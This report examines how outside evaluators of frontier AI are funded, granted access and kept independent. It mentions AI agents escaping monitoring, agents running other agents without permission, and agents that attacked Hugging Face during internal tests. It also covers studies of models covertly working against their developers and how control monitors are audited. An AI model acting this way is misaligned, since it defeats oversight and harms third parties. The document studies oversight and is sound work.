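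Contracts are another fixed cost, but a harder one to estimate. ProPublica's summary of METR's accounts doesn't list legal fees separately. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, each of which has its own lawyers and confidential information. Contracts also take time. CNBC reported that in October 2026, a month after Altman promised to embed evaluators, OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. A large evaluator can do other work during such a delay, but a small one may run out of money or accept whatever terms the developer offers.

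### Who received the money

Most of the large sums went to organisations or founders with a track record. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at the conference organisation TED, committed about $38 million to a joint project of METR and RAND, a long-established research institute (RAND, 2024). METR calls this its first institutional-scale funding, and it came more than a year after METR tested GPT-4. AVERI was new in 2026, but its founder, Brundage, had spent seven years at OpenAI.

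Vals AI is the clearest case of newcomers raising a lot of money. Its founders started it out of Stanford, according to 8VC's *Announcing Our Investment in Vals*, and Sacra's *Vals AI* records a first round of $5 million in April 2024. Investors were backing a product that companies would pay for, and Vals AI mostly measures commercial performance. Its newer tests of hacking and of AI's ability to improve itself are closer to the concerns of an oversight body, but it is too early to tell whether they will cover their costs.

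Epoch AI was also new when it received its first listed grant, almost $2 million in June 2022. The grant came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has since supplied about 96% of the money Epoch AI lists. A single grant in October 2026 makes up 45% of the total. These shares leave out small donations, income from contracts and one grant with no published amount, but they are so high that including these would not much change how heavily Epoch AI appears to depend on Coefficient Giving. To replace Coefficient Giving's funding, the other listed donors would have to give many times what they have given so far.

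METR's support looks broader. It thanks more than a dozen foundations, funds and individuals, but gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell whether one of them provides most of the money. Some donors also support more than one evaluator. Coefficient Giving supports AVERI and Epoch AI, Schmidt Sciences supports METR and Epoch AI, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has given to METR and AVERI. If one large donor changed its mind, several evaluators could therefore lose funding at once. Some donors also have ties to the developers. AVERI accepts money from the developers' non-executive employees, which METR refuses.

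Founders without a track record have a few ways to start an oversight body. An existing organisation can host them, as the Alignment Research Center did with METR and Rethink Priorities did with Apollo. This gives them a legal home and some of the host's reputation, but they first have to persuade the host. Founders with something to sell can seek venture capital. Shared tools also help a little. RAND and METR undertook to publish the methods from their joint project, partly to make it easier for newer organisations to start. None of these options quite suits someone who wants to inspect developers for the public's benefit but has neither a commercial product nor contacts in the field.

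### Pooled funding

Freedman told CNBC that evaluators who depend on developers' fees might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. Koivula and Tlaie instead propose that developers pay into a pooled fund, which would both choose and pay the assessors.

One proposal would have each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, to a shared fund. If five companies paid, the fund would have $50 million to $250 million, or 6 to 30 times what METR spent in 2024. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period, and they could report interference through a protected channel.

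The first difficulty is getting AI companies to pay, and to keep paying after a damaging report. Koivula and Tlaie propose starting with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, which could provide the initial money. This is practical, but it would let the companies under inspection shape the fund from the start. A company that refused to join would save money and might also avoid scrutiny. Without a law or pressure from customers or insurers, the others would have little reason to stay.

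If the charge were based on capital spending, a developer that rents its computing from a cloud company would pay much less than one that builds its own data centres, even if both train equally powerful models. Basing the charge on total computing spending would be fairer, though companies might argue over what to count.

Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to have a proven record in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and strong internal security. Both conditions are sensible, but they favour organisations that already have money. The fund could offset this by paying for a newcomer's security and pairing it with an experienced evaluator on a first project. Rotation would need some support like this to work, because there are so few qualified assessors.

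The fund would also probably have little effect on staffing in its first year or two. If the number of capable people stayed the same, evaluators would spend much of the new money on higher salaries as they bid for one another's staff. Over several years, steady funding could draw more people into the profession, because they could expect the money to last beyond the next grant.

Anthropic says it prefers pooled or government funding in the long run. For now, it is paying directly for the embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, citing the urgency of the work, according to CNBC. METR and other nonprofits planned to fund similar pilots themselves. METR already receives some public money through Britain's AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office. Neither arrangement requires developers to contribute, and Anthropic could stop paying Accenture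 whenever their contract allows.

### Organisations that nobody founded

Financial records, like business registers, leave out attempts that failed early. Every organisation in the table got far enough to publish accounts, announce a grant or attract a reporter, so the table makes money look easier to raise than it is. Barnes's statement that METR can raise what it needs describes the best-known evaluator in the field, in a year when a major incident had made its work front-page news.

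The hiring evidence is also incomplete. A salary range doesn't show who turned the job down, or whether their reason was the lack of shares, the uncertain future or a dislike of working under six levels of confidentiality. Evaluators' records of refused job offers would help fill this gap, and grant-makers' files on rejected applications would help fill the one in the funding evidence. Neither set of records would include a researcher who considered founding an evaluator, worked out what the security and computing would cost, and took a job at a developer instead.

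## Access: what evaluators' own reports show

Even a well-funded, well-staffed evaluator can examine only what a developer agrees to show it. In January 2026, outside evaluators could typically question a model and read its answers, but they had little technical information and days rather than weeks to work, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By November, six METR employees had desks inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to host six people from Apollo for four months.

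### What an evaluator can ask for

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time. They define three access levels, which they think match the kinds of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information about the model | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
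| AL1 | Send it prompts and read its outputs (black-box access) | Minimal | A minor update to an existing model |
| AL2 | Also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words (grey-box access) | Substantial | A release far more capable than the last one |
| AL3 | Inspect all its internal workings and train it further (white-box access) | Comprehensive | A release decision that depends on the result |

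Seeing the probabilities helps because dangerous behaviour can be rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous question once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 200 times has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of never seeing that answer. Cutting that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 tries, which a short deadline or a cap on queries may rule out. With grey-box access, the evaluator can take a known dangerous answer and see how likely the model is to produce it, but this won't reveal a dangerous answer that nobody thought to check.

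An evaluator doesn't need a copy of the model for any of this, because the developer can offer even deep access through a controlled interface. Access still carries risks for the developer. Researchers have used a model's probabilities to work out hidden details of its design, and a malicious evaluator could use a version that never refuses requests to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage such risks with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, escorts and reading rooms on company premises.

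An invented example shows the differences between the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. A developer claims that none of its AI agents escaped its monitoring last year. At AAL-1, the auditor might test the monitoring of one system and accept the company's list of where its agents run. At AAL-2, the auditor would also read incident records, interview staff and look at the rest of the company. At AAL-3, the auditor might collect the logs directly instead of accepting copies. At AAL-4, the auditor would need to be able to catch deliberate deception, such as a data centre missing from the list. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

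Charnock and colleagues' access levels don't cover which employees an evaluator may talk to or what it may publish, two terms that evaluators and developers argued over for much of autumn 2026. A contract can give an evaluator broad access to the model and still strictly limit both.

### METR's report on four companies

METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) describes fairly typical terms for a pre-release test. METR could query the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its coding tool and answered METR's questions in writing. This access was much better than in the GPT-4 pilot, when METR never had the released version. But METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve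 what it published.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR negotiated with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. All four let it test their most capable internal models. According to METR, they also supplied information about how they used and monitored AI agents internally, and some privately reported incidents of agents misbehaving. The report covered February and March. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring and negotiating the pilot, which gives some idea of the work required before testing could start.

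METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running a small group of agents without permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. It says its broad and deep access let it set this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. That seems right, because a test of a single model before release can't show what the company's own staff would notice. Still, METR partly relied on the companies' word. Its evidence that monitoring would work included their statement that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. An auditor at a higher assurance level would want to check that statement against the training records.

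### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one METR researcher and one Redwood researcher worked inside OpenAI to test the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

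OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had a contractual right to redact before publication. METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions on their own authority, so readers of the summary cannot judge how much is missing.

METR and Redwood had better terms for their August investigation of the Hugging Face attack than for their other OpenAI project that summer. The August report noted where OpenAI had removed something, so the public knew much more about what it wasn't seeing. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

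Less than a month after METR and Redwood published their criticisms on 22 October, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR for further work. This is some evidence against the prediction that evaluators lose access after critical reports, but it is only one case. OpenAI had by then publicly promised to give evaluators access, and dropping its best-known critic would have been embarrassing.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

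From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company provided interviews with staff and data on training, computing and the results of unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In its report, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

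Access to unreleased models changed the estimated speed-up a little. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. When METR included newer, unreleased models, the figure rose to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is consistent with the earlier figure. Access to employees' opinions helped less. In informal polls on the company's Slack, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

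METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. The comparison required access to the private version.

Readers of METR's report are now in a similar position. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, and METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than METR would like. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that the removals included the analysis of what might slow further progress. This is a serious loss, because METR was not confident of its conclusion that it had seen no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, and other researchers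 could have helped to check it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. His argument has some force, because an explanation of what speeds up AI research also helps anyone who wants to do so. But only people who have read the removed passages can judge whether they would help a rival. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version of an audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator who had read METR's full report could at least tell the public whether the removals were reasonable.

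### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour (actions contrary to the developer's intentions) in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. It can set its own priorities within agreed limits, sample versions of the model from different points in training, and see monitoring records. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

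Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. That description is fair, and useful work of this kind shouldn't count as oversight merely because outsiders do it.

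Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its six staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. They will test four claims:

- that training did not reward such behaviour
- that strong tests do not bring it out
- that it has not happened when OpenAI's own staff used the models
- that the models' reasoning would give it away

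If all six work full time, Apollo will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI, compared with six for the METR and Redwood exercise.

Apollo will have less freedom in choosing whom it talks to. OpenAI approves the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts the team, Apollo has to tell the company before having a substantive conversation.

The agreement also restricts how Apollo can use what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor during training. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls an attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the training records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's statement.

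The rule protects the public from workplace rumors and gives Apollo a reason to look for better evidence than one person's memory. It also prevents OpenAI from concealing that it declined. But Apollo can look only at records OpenAI has agreed to provide, so even its independent checks depend partly on OpenAI. The rule works best when Apollo already has broad access to records.

### How far the contracts match the promises

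On 12 September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories, who included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, said evaluators should be independent and able to talk directly to the company's board. They also said companies should admit several organisations with different expertise and should not retaliate against them for unflattering findings by suing them or cutting off their funding.

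Anthropic came closer to these conditions than OpenAI did. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes the limits on Apollo's access to OpenAI's records.

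| | Forum's letter (September) | METR at Anthropic (October) | Apollo at OpenAI (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and records | What senior staff doing similar risk work can see, except customers' and other third parties' sensitive data | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material on agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold some for technical, security or commercial reasons |
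| Conversations with staff | Candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff | Open sharing, with Anthropic's encouragement | Interviews with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Full editorial control; the company may remove material for a limited time to protect specific interests | No veto for Anthropic; it may remove material in narrow categories, and METR may object publicly | Apollo's own conclusions; OpenAI may remove confidential evidence but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

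Anthropic's most important departure from the letter is probably that it excludes model architecture, the design of the model. Sometimes the design affects safety directly. For instance, METR's argument in the Frontier Risk Report relied on knowing that the companies' best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when an assessment really requires them, after internal approval.

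Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised OpenAI's agreements as too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators notice what they have missed, and that access to Slack would let evaluators see what employees tell one another.

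Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them and he thought it had chosen good evaluators. But he judged that they did not meet Altman's promise. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the stronger promise of 12 September, which suggested to him that OpenAI was retreating.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

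Ahmad was describing access to models, while Von Arx was mostly complaining about access to people and their messages, so both have a point. OpenAI is right that the industry has no agreed standard, but its evaluators had a published letter setting out minimum conditions two months before OpenAI announced the agreements, and three of Transluce's leaders had signed it. If Von Arx is right about who can talk to employees, the agreements with at least two of the four organisations fall short of those conditions. Evaluators may have decided that four months of limited access was worth more than waiting for better terms, and they were probably right, but each such decision makes limited terms look normal.

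### Fear of leaks to rivals

The developers' main reason for caution is that METR and other evaluators work for several of them. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI worried that people working inside one company could take its secrets to another. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

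Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to people familiar with the talks, after Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control" and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Anthropic said the sources' account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could decide their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but was not seeking approval over the full text. Anthropic's terms for METR the following week were less restrictive than strict editorial control.

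Evaluators can spread companies' secrets without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who reviews several companies may carry practical knowledge from one to another. Someone who has seen one company solve a training problem can hardly forget the solution when a rival describes the same problem.

But the proposed protections would make some evaluations worse. Employees are less likely to be candid with a colleague watching. A rule against working at two developers at once would also use up the few people able to do this work. METR's six embedded staff are already more than a tenth of its employees. Anthropic's arrangement instead keeps the METR team's findings from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects confidential information, but it also prevents METR from combining those findings with what it learns elsewhere.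 The Frontier Risk Report was valuable partly because one organisation had looked at four companies in the same way.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. He said in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no more details.

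Wang's case may be different. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that the three said in their joint letter that she had accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and told an executive about it. They also wrote that they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when communicating with outsiders.

OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the company's investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The company did not publish the details. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report whose sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential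 information with an outside safety organisation.

Both sides mention contact with an outside organisation. They disagree about whether the researchers shared something they shouldn't have, and an outsider can't settle that without knowing what they shared and what the rules said at the time. An evaluator might have been able to help, but METR was involved, so it could not be a neutral judge.

Whoever is right, the dismissals probably made other employees more cautious. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This partly supports OpenAI's later list of approved interviewees, since people on it at least know they may talk. But an employee who is worried about a project and isn't on the list now has an obvious reason to keep quiet. The three urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with outside evaluators. OpenAI continued that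 work, but the November agreements restrict the kind of informal contact that seems to have been at issue.

### Testing without an agreement

A researcher who has no agreement with the developer can still test a publicly available model. The results are harder to interpret because the product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits can prevent enough repeated trials. Testing the safeguards also involves trying to get around them, which developers' terms of service commonly forbid. A developer that enforces this rule can close the researcher's account or threaten legal action.

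In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers called on AI companies to provide a safe harbour, a commitment not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. This had not led to general protection by January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues recommended that policymakers and developers introduce safe harbours. Their version covers researchers and auditors who follow established good practice, and they want it to ensure that someone remains liable for any harm. Requiring good practice is reasonable, but if developers decide what counts as good practice, a safe harbour could protect only the evaluators they already like.

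Open-weight models pose much less of an access problem, because anyone can download and run them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations since March 2023 and marks three as having no company involvement. All three covered Chinese models with public weights, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Every listed evaluation of an OpenAI or Anthropic model was a partnership with the company.

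A safe harbour would mostly help small groups, which are the least able to negotiate a contract or defend a lawsuit. It would not have helped anyone detect the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them in internal tests. To study risks that arise before release, researchers need the developer to give them access as well as a safe harbour.

### Whether newcomers get in

New organisations can get some access quickly. In its first year, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's fine-tuning tool before its release. METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 in 2023, when it was still a team inside another nonprofit. Both groups then took about three and a half years to reach the access arrangements they had in autumn 2026.

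No newly founded nonprofit has received the deepest access. Transluce, the youngest nonprofit among OpenAI's four evaluators, had launched two years earlier, and its chief executive was already an established Berkeley researcher. Anthropic placed only METR in the highest of its three tiers of access. SecureBio, which had already published a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, was in the lowest tier. Evaluators in that tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

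Anthropic openly treats new evaluator firms differently. It told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve their reports while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company. Anthropic has a sensible reason for this, since a new firm may misunderstand what it sees or have poor security. But this contract term adds to the liability of newness, because a firm that can publish only what Anthropic approves will find it hard to build a public record of independence.

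The tiers could still help newcomers if evaluators can move up on fair terms. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review. If SecureBio criticises the company severely and then moves up, other newcomers would have good reason to take the same route. Public conditions for promotion would help, because Anthropic then couldn't simply promote the evaluators it found easiest to work with.

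It is hard to tell whether a track record or personal ties matter more for getting access, because successful evaluators tend to have both. Beth Barnes had worked at OpenAI before founding METR, but METR had also spent years testing models by the time Anthropic gave it employee-like access. A useful comparison would be an evaluator with strong published work and no personal ties to a developer. Such a group may have asked for access and received no answer, in which case there would be no evaluation to read.

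### Missing cases

Published reports leave out refusals of access almost by definition. METR treats its relationships with developers and its non-public access as confidential to varying degrees, so readers of its website may not learn of failed negotiations. Smaller evaluators may have signed similar agreements and have less freedom to complain about them. Developers that admit no evaluators also avoid the embarrassment of a published list of redactions. The deepest engagements since July 2026 were all at Anthropic or OpenAI, and the criticism they attracted does not suggest that Google or Meta is more open.

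Evaluators can also be wrong about how much they saw. When METR calls its access "unprecedented", it is comparing it with earlier access, not with everything the company has, which METR doesn't know. An evaluator may believe it received all the relevant records because it never learned that others existed. Talking to employees is one of the few ways to find out, so the approved list matters a great deal.

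Developers could fill part of the gap by publishing how many access requests they received, how many they refused, and why. Evaluators could keep a list of everything they asked for and what they got. Comparing those lists across developers would show whether small and new organisations receive worse terms for the same kind of work, which the successful cases alone cannot show.

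## Independence and trust: what conflict-of-interest reviews show

When a developer removes the evidence behind a finding, readers have to trust the evaluator who reported it. They can reasonably want to know who funds the evaluator, where its staff used to work and where they might work next. A new evaluator has trouble giving reassuring answers, because most of the people competent to judge a frontier model come from the developers or could be hired by them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists conflicts of interest and the need for information and skill among the main difficulties in deciding who should design the tests.

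Suppose an evaluator must choose between two candidates to investigate how OpenAI trains its models. The first spent three years on OpenAI's training team. She knows which records exist and which explanations sound wrong, but she has friends there and may still own shares. The second is a hospital safety inspector who has never met anyone from the company. He has no reason to go easy on OpenAI, but he would depend on its staff to explain most of what he saw.

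Former employees don't all lean the same way, either. Some stay fond of their old colleagues, while others left because they disagreed with them.

### What AEF-1 requires

The evaluators' main attempt at common rules is AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), so at least one organisation that uses the standard also helped write it.

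Under AEF-1, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. A checklist turns these duties into specific questions, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The standard also covers ownership stakes.

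In its open letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum asked that embedded evaluators have full editorial control and be financially separate from frontier developers. The Forum said developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. Accenture would struggle to meet the condition on other business because it promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. Apollo might too, if it sells its new safety products to the developers it evaluates.

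The letter lists three early adopters of AEF-1: Transluce in an evaluation of how models handle mental health, METR in its Frontier Risk Report, and SecureBio in its published principles. Adoption is voluntary and has already been useful, since SecureBio's completed checklist showed the public how little time SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model. But that answer mainly embarrassed OpenAI, and evaluators have less reason to be thorough when a question concerns their own friends and former employers.

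### Bak-Coleman's review

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the funding and staffing links between AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve members. He used AI extensively to build the map, gave sources for the connections, and asked readers to report mistakes. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes.

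His main example is Page Hedley, who runs the organisation Guidelight. Hedley was OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, a fellow at a Georgetown University centre with effective altruist funding, and head of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

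Of the employers on Hedley's list, only OpenAI is a company that an evaluator would inspect. The others raise a different concern because they place him in a community that shares funders and beliefs. A donor who owns part of a developer gains if evaluators reassure the public, while one who fears that AI will wipe out humanity may prefer evaluators who look hard for signs of that danger. Bak-Coleman, who calls such fears crank claims, counts both kinds of tie against the evaluators' independence, but the two would push findings in opposite directions. Some donors may well have both motives.

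He asks how people would feel if shareholders in BP and Shell funded the charities that back the oil industry's inspectors. The comparison is fair about the money but less so about the motives, because few oil investors, unlike some AI investors, also fund research into whether their industry will cause human extinction.

Bak-Coleman expected evaluators to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that he is criticising the structure rather than anyone's intentions, and that public perception matters as well as actual influence. He is right about perception, since a body can't declare itself legitimate. But selling shares does remove a financial interest, and critics who don't acknowledge this give evaluators less reason to sell.

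People involved in the Forum answered him privately by pointing to AEF-1. Five days after his first article, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, went through the standard and found gaps:

- The employment question covers people who work for a developer now, but not those who left last month, recently finished consulting for it or have a job offer from it.
- The rule on control applies to the developer under evaluation, so a rival developer could control the evaluator, though the evaluator would have to disclose a rival's ownership stake.
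- Ties to family, friends and colleagues get too little attention. In his invented example, a man gives his sister his shares in an AI company and then evaluates it.
- A developer can use the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation.
- Donors can own undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

He also complains that AEF-1 ignores a large literature on conflicts of interest. By his count, nearly all of its 39 references are specific to AI, and about a third are to the Forum's own circle. Medical journal editors have managed with a conflict-of-interest policy of about a page.

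AEF-1's general duty to disclose could cover most of these ties. Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific question on the checklist would catch the conflicts in his invented example. That is still a weakness, because people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it.

### The cases he cites

Bak-Coleman's first case is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator had discussed a job with the company, yet METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The answer was accurate because discussing a job is not employment. METR also disclosed the talks in the same assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR explained that the evaluator had received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the evaluator's work. Bak-Coleman links to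 METR's disclosure but mentions neither the refusal nor the review.

METR told readers more than the checklist question required, but its precaution may still have been too weak. The project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, so one person could have had a lot of influence on it. A reviewer can spot a conclusion that is too generous, but will find it harder to notice that the evaluator never asked Anthropic's staff an awkward question. Taking the evaluator off the project as soon as the talks began would have been safer, if METR had someone to take over.

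The second case is stronger. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his old job. Cunningham had written about the move on his own website, but readers of a risk report shouldn't have to research the careers of everyone who worked on it.

Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI credits him as a contributor to its safety documentation for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o. Bak-Coleman found the consulting work on Hewitt's website but does not say whether Transluce's report also mentioned it. Readers would need to know that to judge Transluce.

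The fourth case concerns ownership. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors. Goodfire itself had announced the investment. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work because of it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the stake had an effect, it would probably make Goodfire harder on OpenAI. OpenAI presumably knew about the investment and chose Goodfire anyway, so the bigger problem is for the public, who might wonder whether a harsh finding helped a rival.

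These cases show that AEF-1 needs a question about recent work, although none shows that a tie changed a finding. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant, and under that rule Cunningham would have had to declare his job at OpenAI. A similar question would burden evaluators very little, because they would only have to declare a tie, not stand aside. METR, for example, could keep its former OpenAI employees and identify them.

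For more serious ties, American heart specialists have a rule that suits a field with few experts. When a panel writes treatment guidelines, a member with a relevant tie to a company can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations the tie affects. The rule also covers ties to companies with competing products, so it would apply to Goodfire's case. An AI evaluator could likewise let a former OpenAI engineer explain OpenAI's systems to the team while others drew the conclusions.

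### How evaluators protect their independence

METR and Apollo Research have opposite policies on payment. METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, and believes this helps keep its research accurate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a policy of generally charging developers the market rate, on the grounds that evaluators deserve fair pay. The policy rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as grants and other investments from organisations Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer cannot take part in that developer's evaluation. Transluce also publishes an independence and transparency policy.

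METR's policy sounds stricter, but METR accepts free use of the companies' models. It has acknowledged, as NPR reported, that this and its work on unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". An outsider could at least ask what Apollo charges. But a company that depends on fees may have to lay people off when a client leaves, whereas METR could probably keep paying its staff, though its free computing would be harder to replace.

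METR's conflict policy also includes a test that staff can apply to any tie. They write down the full details of a conflict and how the person contributed, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test is better than any question about current employment because it also covers job offers, friendships and free computing. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess how an outsider would react. METR could check those guesses, for instance by showing a few dozen readers the same report with and without the details of a conflict and comparing how much they trusted it.

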